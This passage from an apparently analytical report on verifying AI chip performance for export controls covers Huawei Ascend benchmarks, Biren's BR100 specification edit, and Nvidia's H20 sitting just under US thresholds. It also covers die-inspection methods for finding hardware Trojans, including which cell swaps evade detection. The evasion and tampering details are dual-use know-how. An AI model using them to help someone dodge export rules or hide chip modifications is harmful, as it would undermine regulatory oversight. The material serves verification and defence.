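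One 910B reached 259 trillion, so the published peak of 256 trillion must be wrong for that chip. The 256 trillion figure may describe a slower version or may have been copied from the original 910. The measurement fits a peak of either 280 or 295 trillion. A peak of 400 trillion is also possible, since a poorly optimized program might reach only 65 per cent of the peak.

The same reasoning gives a minimum number of cores. At 1.8 GHz, 17 cores could do at most 251 trillion operations per second, so the 910B must have at least 18 working cores, unless its clock is faster or each core does more per cycle than Huawei says. One die of the 910C must have at least 22 working cores at 1.85 GHz, so total speed alone can't show whether it has 24 or 25.

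Comparing the two chips gives only weak evidence that the 910C die has 25 cores rather than 24. The die was 1.25 times as fast as the 910B, exactly the ratio of 25 cores to 20. With 24 cores, it would have needed a clock about 4 per cent faster than the 910B's. But Huawei's ratings already imply a clock 3 per cent faster, and either chip may have slowed down to stay within its power limit.

The number format used in a test also affects how high a TPP the test can establish. The 910C die reached 132 trillion operations per second in HF32, a mode that takes 32-bit inputs and is rated at half the speed of the 16-bit mode. Even if a regulator counted all 32 bits, this result would establish a TPP of only about 4,200 for the die, compared with 5,200 from the 16-bit test.

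### Speeds on whole language models

The CloudMatrix384 paper also reports tests of a whole language model, DeepSeek-R1, converted to 8-bit integers. Huawei used 256 chips, 96 to process prompts and 160 to generate answers. In the normal configuration, each prompt-processing chip handled 5,655 tokens (pieces of words) per second. The paper's higher figure of 6,688 tokens per second is a projection that assumes the work is divided perfectly evenly among the chips.

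DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and each parameter takes about two operations. Reading 5,655 tokens per second therefore requires roughly 5,655 × 37 billion × 2 = 418 trillion operations per second, or 28 per cent of the chip's 8-bit peak. This excludes some of the work of relating tokens to one another. When writing, each chip produced 1,943 tokens per second, which by the same calculation uses about 10 per cent of the peak.

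Token generation speed also depends heavily on the test conditions. When Huawei allowed up to 50 milliseconds per token and used short prompts and answers, each chip generated 2,733 tokens per second. With a limit of 15 milliseconds and longer prompts, it generated 538. Neither figure is much use for checking the rating, because the chip was waiting for data much of the time. The effect was more extreme when Xue and colleagues multiplied matrices by single vectors, which takes very little arithmetic per number read. The speed fell to between 0.7 and 1.5 trillion operations per second.

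For comparison, Huawei cites results that DeepSeek reported for the H800. When writing answers, each chip generated 1,850 tokens per second in DeepSeek's commercial service and 2,325 in a separate test. That test ran 128 requests at a time on each chip, compared with 96 in Huawei's test. A regulator can conclude that Huawei's chip and the H800 perform at a similar level on this task, but can't calculate either chip's TPP from the comparison.

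DeepSeek may also make independent tests of Ascend chips easier. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several of its programs, including its matrix-multiplication library. Getting the same speed from DeepSeek's library and Huawei's would be better evidence of a chip's performance than a result from Huawei's alone. But DeepSeek is not neutral, since Shan and Patel, who write for SemiAnalysis, describe the two companies as dependent on each other. DeepSeek can't buy enough computing power elsewhere, they write, and Huawei has no leading AI laboratory to prove its chips.

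### The Ascend 950 and Huawei's own formats

The 910 series handles 8-bit integers but has no circuits for 8-bit floating-point numbers. The Ascend 950 series adds 8-bit and 4-bit floating point. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator*, Huawei launched the Atlas 350 card, the first product with the Ascend 950PR, in March 2026 and claims it performs 1,560 trillion 4-bit operations per second. This gives a TPP of 1,560 × 4 = 6,240.

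Huawei's figures again differ between products. *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei claims 8 exaflops (8 million trillion operations per second) in 8-bit floating point and 16 exaflops in 4-bit for a cluster of 8,192 chips from the series. That is about 980 trillion and 1,950 trillion operations per second per chip, or a TPP of about 7,800 in either format. The Atlas 350 is a fifth slower and has 112 gigabytes of memory, while the 950PR can have 128, so Huawei may have disabled part of the chip for this product.

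Shan and Patel published microbenchmarks of the 950PR's computing and memory speed in October 2026, in an article for paying subscribers. These microbenchmarks are a much better starting point for checking Huawei's claims than the company's statement that the Atlas 350 is 2.87 times as fast as Nvidia's H20. Tom's Hardware points out that nobody can verify that comparison in 4-bit arithmetic, because the H20 has no 4-bit floating-point circuits.

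Huawei has also designed its own formats, which raise the question of what counts as a number's bit length. For the 8-bit one, HiFloat8, the bit length in the formula is 8, because every number occupies exactly 8 bits even though the format divides them differently from number to number. *Ascend HiFloat8 Format for Deep Learning* (2024) explains that a few bits after the sign determine how the remaining bits are split between the number's scale and its digits. Numbers near 1 get three binary digits after the point, and very large or very small ones get as few as one.

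The 4-bit format, HiFloat4, is less clear because its numbers share scaling factors. Zhao, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Low-Bit Inference on Ascend NPUs*, a Huawei study, describe blocks of 64 numbers:

- The 64 numbers take 4 bits each: 256 bits
- The whole block shares one 8-bit scale: 8 bits
- Each group of eight shares a 1-bit factor: 8 bits
- Each group of four shares another 1-bit factor: 16 bits

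The total is 288 bits, or 4.5 bits per number. Using 4.5 as the bit length would raise the Atlas 350's TPP from 6,240 to 7,020. The US definition most naturally gives a bit length of 4, because it counts the inputs to the multiplication and the chip applies the 8-bit scale only once per block. The 1-bit factors are harder to classify, because if the circuits use them to shift each number before multiplying, the actual inputs are longer than 4 bits.

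TPP also does not reflect that some 4-bit formats are more useful than others. Zhao and colleagues converted the language model Qwen3-8B to several of them with simple rounding. Its average test score fell by 72 per cent with 4-bit integers, 10 per cent with the industry format MXFP4, 3.5 per cent with HiFloat4 and 2.9 per cent with Nvidia's NVFP4. A chip that was fast only with 4-bit integers could have the same TPP as the Atlas 350 but be useless for this model.

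It is unclear whether the 950PR has circuits for HiFloat4. In *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs*, another Huawei study, Taghian, Peng and colleagues (2026) state that no Ascend chip yet runs HiFloat4 or MXFP4 natively. They simulated both with 16-bit arithmetic and measured no speeds. Their paper appeared in April 2026, a month after the Atlas 350 launch. They may have finished the work before they had access to the new chip, or the chip's 4-bit mode may work differently from what the launch figures suggest.

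A tester could time the same multiplication in 4-bit and 8-bit formats. If the 4-bit version were no faster, the chip would probably be converting the numbers to 8 bits first. This would matter a great deal to buyers but might not change the TPP. In Huawei's figures for the cluster, 8-bit arithmetic runs at half the 4-bit speed, so the TPP would be about 7,800 even if the 4-bit claim were false.

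### Which limits the gap affects

For the 910C, measured performance is close enough to the maximum calculated from the chip's structure for most purposes. If each die can sustain 324 trillion operations per second while both are running, the package has a TPP of at least 10,400, compared with a calculated maximum of about 12,100. A regulator could confidently place it above a limit of 10,000. For an estimate of national computing power, an error of this size matters less than not knowing how many chips Huawei has made.

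The 910B is harder to assess. Its measured TPP is about 4,100 and its calculated TPP is about 4,700, both below 4,800. But if its die has the same 25 cores as a 910C die and Huawei has switched off five of them, running all 25 at 1.85 GHz would raise the TPP to about 6,100. Better benchmarks of the chip as sold could not rule this out. The regulator would need to count the cores on the die and find out how Huawei had disabled any that were switched off.

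## Biren's BR100 and Nvidia's H20: chips specified to fall under US limits

Huawei has little to gain from keeping the 910B under a US limit, because the United States already restricts Huawei as a company. Biren and Nvidia had much more at stake, because Biren, a Shanghai start-up, needed TSMC to make its chips, and Nvidia wanted to keep selling to China. Both published specifications that put a chip slightly below a US limit.

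### What the limits measured in 2022 and 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the first US limits on AI chips on 7 October 2022. The limits applied only to chips that met two conditions. First, a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations, had to be at least 4,800. The later total processing performance (TPP) measure is calculated the same way. Second, the chip had to exchange data with other chips quickly. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives the threshold as 600 gigabytes per second or more, added up over all inputs and outputs except those to volatile memory. The transfer rate mattered because developers train large models on many chips that constantly share results.

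A designer could avoid the rules by keeping a chip under either limit. Nvidia slowed the links on two of its chips and sold them in China as the A800 and H800, which Simpson Thacher (2023), a law firm, describes as just outside the scope of the rules. The version of the H800 that researchers later benchmarked has a TPP of about 12,100, two and a half times the speed limit.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the transfer rate and used TPP and performance density (TPP per square millimetre of qualifying silicon) instead. For data-centre chips, the new rule set two bands:

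| Band | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

Chips in either band needed a licence for export to China, but an exception allowed sales of lower-band chips if the exporter notified BIS first.

According to Export Compliance Daily, a US official said the density limit was meant to stop "chiplet workarounds", in which a company combines many smaller chips to match the performance of a large one. If a designer cuts an 800-square-millimetre chip with a TPP of 8,000 into quarters, each quarter has a TPP of only 2,000, well under 4,800. But each quarter also has an area of only 200 square millimetres, so its density is still 10 and it stays in the upper band.

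### Biren's eighth link

Biren presented the BR100 less than two months before the first rule. Hong and Xu (2022), in *壁仞 BR100 GPGPU*, describe a package containing two identical compute dies with a combined area of 1,074 square millimetres. They claim 2,048 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second, or 1,024 trillion in a 16-bit floating-point format. Either figure gives a TPP of 16,384, more than three times the limit.

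Their slides contain enough detail to check that these speeds fit the design:

- One matrix unit, per cycle: 2 × 8 × 8 × 8 = 1,024 16-bit multiply-accumulates
- 16 matrix units in each of 32 clusters: 1,024 × 16 × 32 = 524,288
- At an assumed 1 billion cycles per second: 524,288 × 2 × 1 billion ≈ 1,049 trillion operations per second

This is about 2 per cent more than Biren advertised, so the company's claims are at least consistent with one another.

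Biren could not plausibly get a chip this fast under the limit on processing speed, but its transfer rate was only slightly too high. SemiAnalysis' *How China's Biren Is Attempting To Evade US Sanctions* reports that the BR100 had eight of Biren's own BLink connections, each carrying 64 gigabytes per second, and a connection to the host computer carrying another 128, for a total of 640. After the rule came out, Biren's website listed seven BLinks, which brings the total to 576, below the limit of 600. TechNode's *Alibaba and Biren slow chip performance to bypass US sanctions* (2022), summarising a Financial Times report, gives the same two totals.

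Anyone who had kept the August slides could easily detect the edit and recover the old figure. The slides list eight BLinks and a total external bandwidth of 2.3 terabytes per second. SemiAnalysis puts the memory bandwidth of the single-die version at 819 gigabytes per second, so two dies would have 1,638. Adding the old BLink figure of 640 gives 2,278, which rounds to 2.3 terabytes.

It is unclear whether 576 was the right number to compare with the limit. A senior Biren engineer told the Financial Times that there were several ways to calculate the transfer rate. SemiAnalysis points out that the rule didn't specify whether an "integrated circuit" meant a die or a finished package. The two dies in a BR100 exchange data at 896 gigabytes per second through a connection inside the package. This traffic doesn't count if the circuit is the whole package, because it never leaves the package. If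 each die is a circuit, that connection alone puts each one over 600, so removing a BLink doesn't bring the chip under the limit.

Biren also planned a cheaper product, the BR104, which contains one of the same dies. Its TPP would be about 8,192. Its active external connections carry 256 + 128 = 384 gigabytes per second, well below the limit. The die still has the circuits for the 896-gigabyte-per-second connection to a second die, but they are inactive because the BR104 has only one. Counting them would raise the total to 1,280 gigabytes per second. SemiAnalysis found no US government guidance on whether inactive circuits counted.

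### An edited specification or a changed chip

Bloomberg's *TSMC Suspends Work for Chinese Chip Startup Amid US Curbs* reported in October 2022 that TSMC had suspended production of Biren's advanced chips. The report relied on one anonymous source, who linked the decision to public information that Biren's products outperformed Nvidia's A100, a chip the US had barred from China. TSMC had not yet decided whether Biren's chips met the US threshold when it suspended production, as the Taipei Times also reported.

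Much of that public information came from Biren. Jon Peddie Research's *China's Biren to feel the heat of US sanctions* reports that on 9 September 2022 Biren announced that the BR104 had beaten the A100 in MLPerf, an industry benchmark. This was less than two weeks after the US government told Nvidia to stop exporting the A100 and faster chips to China. An MLPerf result shows how fast a chip runs particular models and is almost no help in determining whether its links carry 576 or 640 gigabytes per second. But a manufacturer worried about breaking the law had good reason to be cautious about any chip whose designer advertised it as better than a banned one.

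Three explanations fit the new figure of 576. Biren may have changed only its website. It may have kept the same die and turned off a link, either in the package or through a setting. Or it may have designed a new die with seven links.

The figure had changed by early November, about a month after the rule, which makes a new die very unlikely. TechNode reports that Alibaba's chip team, which was studying how to slow down its new chip, expected the work to take months and cost more than $10 million. Biren had reportedly begun a redesign too, hoping TSMC would make the redesigned chip. That suggests Biren doubted that a new number on the website would satisfy TSMC.

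Physical evidence could have helped distinguish between the remaining explanations. An X-ray or cross-section of the package might show that the wires from the eighth link were not connected to anything. A photograph of the die would be less helpful, because a link disabled by a setting looks the same as a working one. A tester could also run a benchmark that connects a BR100 to other chips and measures the traffic on every link. If all eight links worked, the new specification would be false. If only seven did, the test would show that one link was off in that sample, but not whether it could be turned back on.

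According to ArentFox Schiff's summary, the rule covers chips that "have or are programmable to have" the prohibited transfer rate. A BR100 with a link that someone could switch back on would therefore still count as a 640-gigabyte chip, even if every unit left the factory with seven links running. To comply, Biren would likely have needed to make a permanent change to the silicon or the package.

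SemiAnalysis concluded that the US government had no way to validate that the eighth link was disabled and so couldn't take the risk. This underestimates what a laboratory could learn from a chip, but it described the government's position fairly, because the 2022 rule did not provide for any inspection. A teardown would also have come too late for TSMC, which had to decide whether to make the modified chips when none yet existed to take apart.

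### How the Biren matter ended

In October 2023, BIS dropped the transfer rate from its rule, so the number of links on the BR100, which BIS had not publicly settled, no longer mattered. The BR100's density is 16,384 ÷ 1,074 ≈ 15.3, and the BR104's is the same because its speed and area are both half as large. Both chips were far into the upper band.

In the same week, BIS put Biren and several of its subsidiaries on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations. The Federal Register's *Entity List Additions* (2023) says they were added because they were involved in developing advanced computing chips, which can support work on weapons and surveillance. It does not accuse them of publishing a false specification. The Standard's *China AI chip firm Biren to launch Hong Kong IPO* reports that being on the Entity List prevented Biren from using TSMC.

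Biren listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and raised $717 million, according to Fortune's *AI chip designer Biren's shares surge 76% on debut in Hong Kong* (2026). Biren Technology's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports revenue of 1,235.5 million yuan for the half-year, up from 58.9 million a year earlier.

Biren now sells chips under other names. An unofficial translation of its December 2025 prospectus, published online by saranormous, says the company developed the BR106 and BR110, then made the BR166 by putting two BR106 dies in one package. The BR100 likewise combined two BR104 dies. The BR106 could be the 2022 die under a new name, a modified version of it, or a new design for a different factory. A teardown would probably settle this, since the process node would show whether TSMC could have made the die, and a photograph would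 show whether it still has the eight links.

### The H20's numbers

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the October 2023 rule closed that market to the A800 and H800. It uses the same die design as the H100, with an area of 814 square millimetres. Nvidia rates the H20 at 296 trillion dense operations per second at 8-bit precision and 148 trillion at 16-bit.

- H20: TPP = 296 × 8 = 2,368; density = 2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9
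- H100: TPP = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832; density = 15,832 ÷ 814 ≈ 19.4

The H20 falls just outside the lower band. Its TPP is 32 points below 2,400, a margin of 1.4 per cent, and its density is below 3.2, the threshold for chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more. Nvidia almost certainly chose the speed to stay within the rule, which was legal. TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Alibaba* reports that AMD also prepared a slower version of its MI300 for China, the MI309, but that it was still too powerful to sell without a licence.

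The large die helps the H20 comply because the formula counts the whole area of the die but only the speed of the product. Nvidia used a big die and left most of its capability idle. A new chip with the same speed and a 500-square-millimetre die would have had a density of 4.7, which falls in the lower band. At that speed, a chip with any die smaller than 740 square millimetres would have been too dense to comply.

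Nvidia limits the H20 by enabling fewer streaming multiprocessors, the units that contain the tensor cores, and by making each one slower. The die design has 144 of these units. The H100 has 132 enabled and the H20 has 78. If the H20's multiprocessors were as fast as the H100's, the chip would do 1,979 × 78 ÷ 132 ≈ 1,169 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about four times its rating.

The difference is probably because the tensor cores in each enabled H20 multiprocessor do about a quarter as much work per cycle as the H100's. A very slow clock is a much less likely explanation, because it would have to run at about 460 million cycles per second, compared with about 1.8 billion for the H100. At that speed, the H20's general-purpose circuits could do only about 9 trillion 32-bit operations per second, but Nvidia rates them at 44 trillion.

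### What a photograph and a benchmark would find

An analyst who photographed an H20 die without knowing the product would see the H100's design and could reasonably give it the H100's score or a higher one. The table shows how the estimate depends on which parts of the chip the analyst assumes are enabled.

| Assumption | Multiprocessors | Trillions of 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Performance density |
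|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 as rated | 78 | 296 | 2,368 | 2.9 |
| H20's multiprocessors at H100 speed | 78 | 1,169 | 9,355 | 11.5 |
| H100 as rated | 132 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 19.4 |
| Every multiprocessor at H100 speed | 144 | 2,159 | 17,271 | 21.2 |

The second row shows that counting enabled multiprocessors is not enough to estimate a chip's speed. An analyst who learned from software that the H20 had 78 enabled, and assumed that each worked normally, would overestimate its speed by a factor of four.

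The speed studies of Hopper chips described earlier tested the H800 and H200 rather than the H20, so the H800 is the best guide to how the H20 would perform in a benchmark. In short tests with random inputs, the H800 reached 94 per cent of its 8-bit floating-point rating. At the same percentage of its own rating, the H20 would reach about 277 trillion operations per second, for a TPP of about 2,220. The H20 should also lose less speed than the H800 in long tests, because its power limit is 400 watts, compared with the H800's 350, and it does about a fifth as much arithmetic.

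A microbenchmark could also show how Nvidia slowed the chip. The H800's largest 16-bit instruction takes 128 cycles. If the H20's tensor cores work at a quarter of the normal rate, the same instruction should take about 512 cycles at an ordinary clock speed. If it still took 128, the slowdown would have to come from a lower clock speed.

The narrow margin makes the choice of clock speed unusually important. An H20 that did 300 trillion 8-bit operations per second would have a TPP of exactly 2,400, which would put it in the lower band. If it beat its rating by 1.3 per cent, as the H800 did in one test, its TPP would be about 2,399. If it beat its rating by 8 per cent, as the RTX 4090 did, its TPP would be about 2,560, well over the threshold. A regulator testing the H20 would therefore have to decide in advance which clock speed counts and how much measurement error to allow. These decisions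 hardly matter for an H100, whose score is more than three times the upper limit.

### Rating the product or the silicon

One argument for rating the H20 as a product, rather than by its silicon, is that almost every large chip has disabled units. The H100 has 12 multiprocessors switched off, and counting them would raise its TPP from 15,832 to about 17,300, a speed that no buyer gets. Rating chips by their silicon would also give a die with dozens of faulty multiprocessors the same score as a perfect one.

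Rating the product also gives better estimates of national computing power. If a country has 100,000 H20s, they can do as many 8-bit operations per second as about 15,000 H100s. An analyst who counted them as H100s would credit the country with nearly seven times the computing power it has.

The US government has in practice treated the H20 according to its product rating. When it imposed a licence requirement on H20 sales to China in April 2025, Nvidia said the government had cited the chip's memory bandwidth and interconnect bandwidth. These properties of the H20 as sold make it good at running trained models but are not counted in TPP, so the government did not need to claim that the chip was faster than its rating.

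The argument for examining the silicon is that a chip's low score lasts only as long as the restriction that causes it. Makers generally restrict chips with fuses, which are set in the factory and meant to be permanent, or with firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware. Nvidia's speed ratings do not show which method it uses for the H20, and a benchmark can't either, because both methods produce the same result when the chip is tested. If someone removed the restrictions, the chip could run up to 6.7 times as fast without any new manufacturing. SemiAnalysis argued similarly in 2022 that the BR104 should be restricted because its die was the same as those in the BR100.

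The wording of the law partly supports each side. The October 2022 phrase "programmable to have" favoured rating a chip by what it could become, but it applied to the transfer rate, and the October 2023 limits have no such phrase. The instruction to use the theoretical maximum fits either reading. The density formula combines the two readings, because it counts disabled circuits in the area but not in the speed. Scaling the H20's area by its share of enabled multiprocessors gives about 441 square millimetres and a density of 5.4, which would put the chip in the lower band. This adjustment is crude, because multiprocessors don't fill the whole die, but it shows that excluding the disabled silicon from both area and speed would have made the H20 harder to sell.

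It is probably better to rate the product and examine the restriction separately. Nvidia could tell BIS confidentially how it limits the chip, and a laboratory could check that samples match the description. How much checking is worthwhile depends on who could remove the restriction and what they would gain. Nvidia has strong reasons not to help its Chinese customers remove it, because doing so would risk its export licences and undercut its more expensive chips. Huawei has no such conflict with Chinese buyers of its 910B. If that chip does have five working cores switched off, Huawei and the chip's owners could both benefit from switching them on, so a low benchmark score would be much less reassuring.

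## Comparing images of a chip with its design files

The teardowns described so far relied on a few measurements and a photograph of the die. An inspector who also has the chip's layout file can check every logic cell against it. The layout file is the drawing a designer sends to the factory, usually in GDSII format, and it gives the shape and position of everything on each layer. Most research on such comparisons comes from computer security, where researchers worry about hardware Trojans, which are malicious changes to a chip's circuits.

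### What the inspector has to photograph

To recover a chip's complete circuit, engineers remove its layers one at a time and photograph each with a scanning electron microscope. Each image covers only a tiny area, so a single layer can take up to 1,000 images, according to *CRESS* (2026). Software stitches each layer's images together, lines up the layers and traces the wires between transistors.

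Comparing images of a chip with its design files is expensive and hard to repeat. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 papers, puts the cost of the equipment at millions of dollars and describes a widening gap between academic research and modern manufacturing processes. Only 30 of the papers came with published tools or data, and the reviewers could reproduce the main results of just seven.

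An inspector who has the layout can skip most of this work and photograph only the bottom layer, which holds the transistors. Most standard cells in a designer's library have a distinctive pattern of vias, the small metal plugs that connect adjacent layers. If the expected pattern appears at every position in the layout, the right cells are probably in place, but this doesn't check the wiring between them.

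### Forty hidden changes in four chips

Puschner, Moos and colleagues (*Red Team vs. Blue Team*, 2023) tested this method on four chips that Moos had designed during his doctoral research. A "red team" hid ten changes per chip, and a "blue team" searched for them without knowing what or where they were. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, Moos made the changes in the layout files because the factory had already made the chips. The comparison works the same way whether the chip or its layout files have changed.

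For each chip, the altered design file showed a filler cell, which only occupies a gap, in four places where the chip had working logic. This simulated an attacker adding a cell. In six other places, the file showed the wrong type of logic cell. The 40 changes across all the chips affected about one cell in 85,000.

The blue team milled into each package, etched away the silicon from the back and photographed the exposed cells. They stitched the images together and matched the result to the layout's coordinates, correcting for slight distortion from the stitching. Their software cut out a picture of each cell. It checked for added cells by searching for vias where the layout showed filler, and for replaced cells by comparing each cell with another of the same type on the same chip.

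| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area (mm²) | 2.089 | 1.848 | 1.052 | 0.962 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms, added cells | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| False alarms, replaced cells | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Microscope time (hours) | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
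| Computing time (hours) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. Dust or debris caused 161 of the 517 false alarms. At 28 nanometres, a single speck or hair can hide a whole row of cells.

The study had only six replaced cells per chip, which is too few to estimate the detection rate precisely. A method that missed a fifth of all replacements would still find all six about a quarter of the time (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26).

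### A second analysis of the same images

A software problem caused the blue team's three misses. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) combined up to 50 examples of each cell type into a clean map of its vias. They then checked whether each cell fitted its own type better than any other. This method found all 24 replaced cells. False alarms for replaced cells fell from 343 to 91 on the 28-nanometre chip, but rose from 6 to more than 5,000 on the 65-nanometre one because the software counted bright specks as vias. The 28-nanometre analysis took about a day on a laptop, plus two to four hours of manual review. The test was less demanding than the original because three of the researchers had worked on the first study and could have known the answers.

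They also found that five pairs of cells in the 28-nanometre library have different functions but the same via pattern. Swapping one cell in a pair for the other would probably escape this kind of inspection, and a sharper microscope might not help. The red team chose its changes at random, but a capable attacker would look for such pairs. Designers can defend against this by leaving those cell types out. When Dorschel and colleagues did so in a 28-nanometre processor design, its area grew by only 0.013 per cent.

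### Whose design is the reference?

Both studies assume that the designer is honest and that someone else tampered with the chip later. For export controls, however, the designer may be the suspect. A company that wanted to hide extra matrix units could include them in both the chip and the layout file, and the two would match. The inspector would also have to work out what the circuits in the file do.

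*Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) describes using a trusted "golden" chip as the reference instead of the design file. The inspector photographs the golden chip and the chip being checked layer by layer and looks for differences. This could show that later chips match one a laboratory has already benchmarked, but someone would still have to establish that the benchmarked chip was what its maker claimed.

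A treaty that requires companies to share design files may not need to cover everything in those files. The files that accompany Puschner, Moos and colleagues' *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs* contain only the outlines and positions of the cells, with anonymous labels for their types, and this is enough to repeat the comparison.

### X-rays

X-ray ptychography can image a chip's wiring without removing the layers. A synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a large building, produces an intense X-ray beam that scans the chip in small overlapping steps. A detector records the pattern of scattered X-rays at each step, and software calculates what structure would produce those patterns. Combining scans from many angles gives a three-dimensional image.

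In a 2024 Nature paper, Tomas Aidukas and colleagues at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland reported that they had imaged a commercial 7-nanometre chip at a resolution of 4 nanometres. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) says that the data took 40 hours to collect, and that a synchrotron upgrade could in theory cut this to one hour. At the published rate of 14,000 resolution elements per second, 40 hours would cover a cube only about 5 micrometres wide.

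The method also damages the chip. The X-rays leave the sample intact, but engineers first have to cut that sample out of the chip, as *Pushing the capabilities of high-resolution X-ray 3D imaging* explains.

A related method, laminography, can image a flat chip without cutting out a sample. *Chip Scan*, by Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues (2020), describes an instrument that can examine areas up to 1.2 centimetres square. The team scanned 300 by 300 micrometres of a chip at 500-nanometre resolution in 30 hours, then a circle 40 micrometres across at 19 nanometres in 60 hours. They also compared part of the wiring in a 16-nanometre chip with its layout file. When they put a false wiring pattern in the file, their software found the mismatch. They projected that a 10,000-fold increase in usable X-rays would allow a scan of a square millimetre at 50 nanometres in under 30 hours.

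High-resolution X-ray methods were still short of that speed when Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025) wrote in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* that they lacked the throughput for large-scale chip inspection. The team planned to speed up scanning by exploiting the regular layers of a chip.

Laboratories without a synchrotron have made progress too. In *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026) scanned about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a 130-nanometre chip in just over 10 hours, down from about 240 hours with their previous detector. Their resolution was 75 to 80 nanometres, which is too coarse for the finest wires in an AI chip. They also had to first grind the sample down to a few micrometres of circuitry.

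### Infrared light through the back

Silicon is opaque to visible light but becomes transparent in the infrared, at wavelengths of around 1,000 to 1,100 nanometres. An inspector can therefore photograph circuits through the back of a die while it is still attached to its circuit board. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, did this with infrared lamps and modified digital cameras, using exposures of several seconds. An inspector would first need to remove any heat sink or metal lid covering the back of the die.

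Huang's images show details as small as about a micrometre. Single logic cells are too small to see clearly, but an inspector can count large blocks and measure a memory block to within a few rows or columns, even on a chip made with a recent process. Huang's method leaves the chip intact, so a laboratory could photograph and benchmark the same one. Electron microscopy destroys its samples, so it can never verify the chip that a customer will use.

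Better lenses resolve finer detail but make scanning slower. Adato, Uyar and colleagues (2016), in *Rapid mapping of digital integrated circuit logic gates via multi-spectral backside imaging*, put the resolution limit at 100 to 150 nanometres with a lens pressed against the silicon. Scanning a square centimetre in steps that fine would take between several hours and tens of days. They proposed identifying each cell by how it reflects different wavelengths and polarisations of light, which would take two to three minutes per square centimetre. In simulations with six types of cell, this method was nearly 90 per cent accurate. At an error rate of one in ten, it would misidentify 150,000 cells on a chip with 1.5 million.

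### Estimating the effort for an 800 mm² accelerator

The four Bochum chips were tiny. A large AI processor covers about 800 square millimetres, and the 28-nanometre result gives a starting point for estimating the microscope time it would need:

- Time per square millimetre: 36 ÷ 0.962 ≈ 37 hours
- 800 square millimetres at the same magnification: about 30,000 hours, or 3.4 years on one microscope
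- Adjustment for smaller cells: Huang puts a 28-nanometre cell at about 800 nanometres tall, while SMIC's N+3 cells are 228, so the same detail needs (800 ÷ 228)² ≈ 12 times as many pixels
- Result: about 370,000 hours, or 42 years on one microscope

The estimate of 370,000 hours is rough and covers only the bottom layer. Imaging time depends heavily on microscope settings, since the 40-nanometre chip took 50 hours per square millimetre, more than the 28-nanometre one. Ten microscopes, each ten times as fast, would finish in about five months. At an assumed $100 an hour, the 370,000 hours of microscope time would cost $37 million.

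False alarms would also increase. At the blue team's 28-nanometre rate, 800 square millimetres would produce about 300,000, before allowing for the greater number of cells on a modern chip.

The table scales the other methods in the same way, for one instrument running continuously. The last column is an estimate in every row.

| Method | Area | Resolution | Time | 800 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
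| X-ray laminography, overview | 0.09 mm² | 500 nm | 30 hours | 30 years |
| X-ray laminography, close-up | 0.0013 mm² | 19 nm | 60 hours | 4,400 years |
| X-ray laminography, projected | 1 mm² | 50 nm | under 30 hours | under 2.7 years |
| Laboratory X-ray scan | about 0.0004 mm² | 75–80 nm | 10 hours | 2,500 years |
| Infrared, one sample per cell (simulated) | 100 mm² | about 750 nm | 2–3 minutes | about 20 minutes |

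An 800-square-millimetre die is also too big for the laminography instrument, so the inspector would have to cut it up.

### A few cells or a whole block

These times apply to a search for changes as small as one cell. Some malicious changes are even harder to find because they alter only the doping, the impurities that control how a transistor conducts. Huang says most inspection methods would miss them, including ordinary electron microscopy, X-ray ptychography and infrared. Special electron-microscope techniques can reveal some doping differences, but Dorschel and colleagues expect that using them across a whole die would be costly and difficult.

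An undeclared block of matrix units would be far larger than a single logic cell. At the finest scale of Huang's photographs, one 2-square-millimetre matrix unit (or "cube unit") from the original Ascend 910 would cover about 1.5 million pixels, while a cell made on a 28-nanometre process would be less than one pixel tall. To raise the 910's peak speed by 10 per cent at the same clock speed, Huawei would have needed about three more units, or 6 square millimetres of silicon. An inspector could find a block that size in an afternoon with an infrared camera or an ordinary die photograph.

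Recognising what the block does is harder. If it looks like the declared matrix units, the inspector has good reason to ask about it. But a maker could also build extra capability into the declared units, such as circuits for an undocumented number format, which would make each unit only slightly larger than necessary. To detect this, the inspector would have to trace the circuits of one unit. For a unit the size of the Ascend's, at the magnification assumed for N+3, this would take roughly 900 microscope hours for each of the finest layers. A coarser image could then show whether the other units seemed to be copies of it.

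### Why firmware doesn't show up

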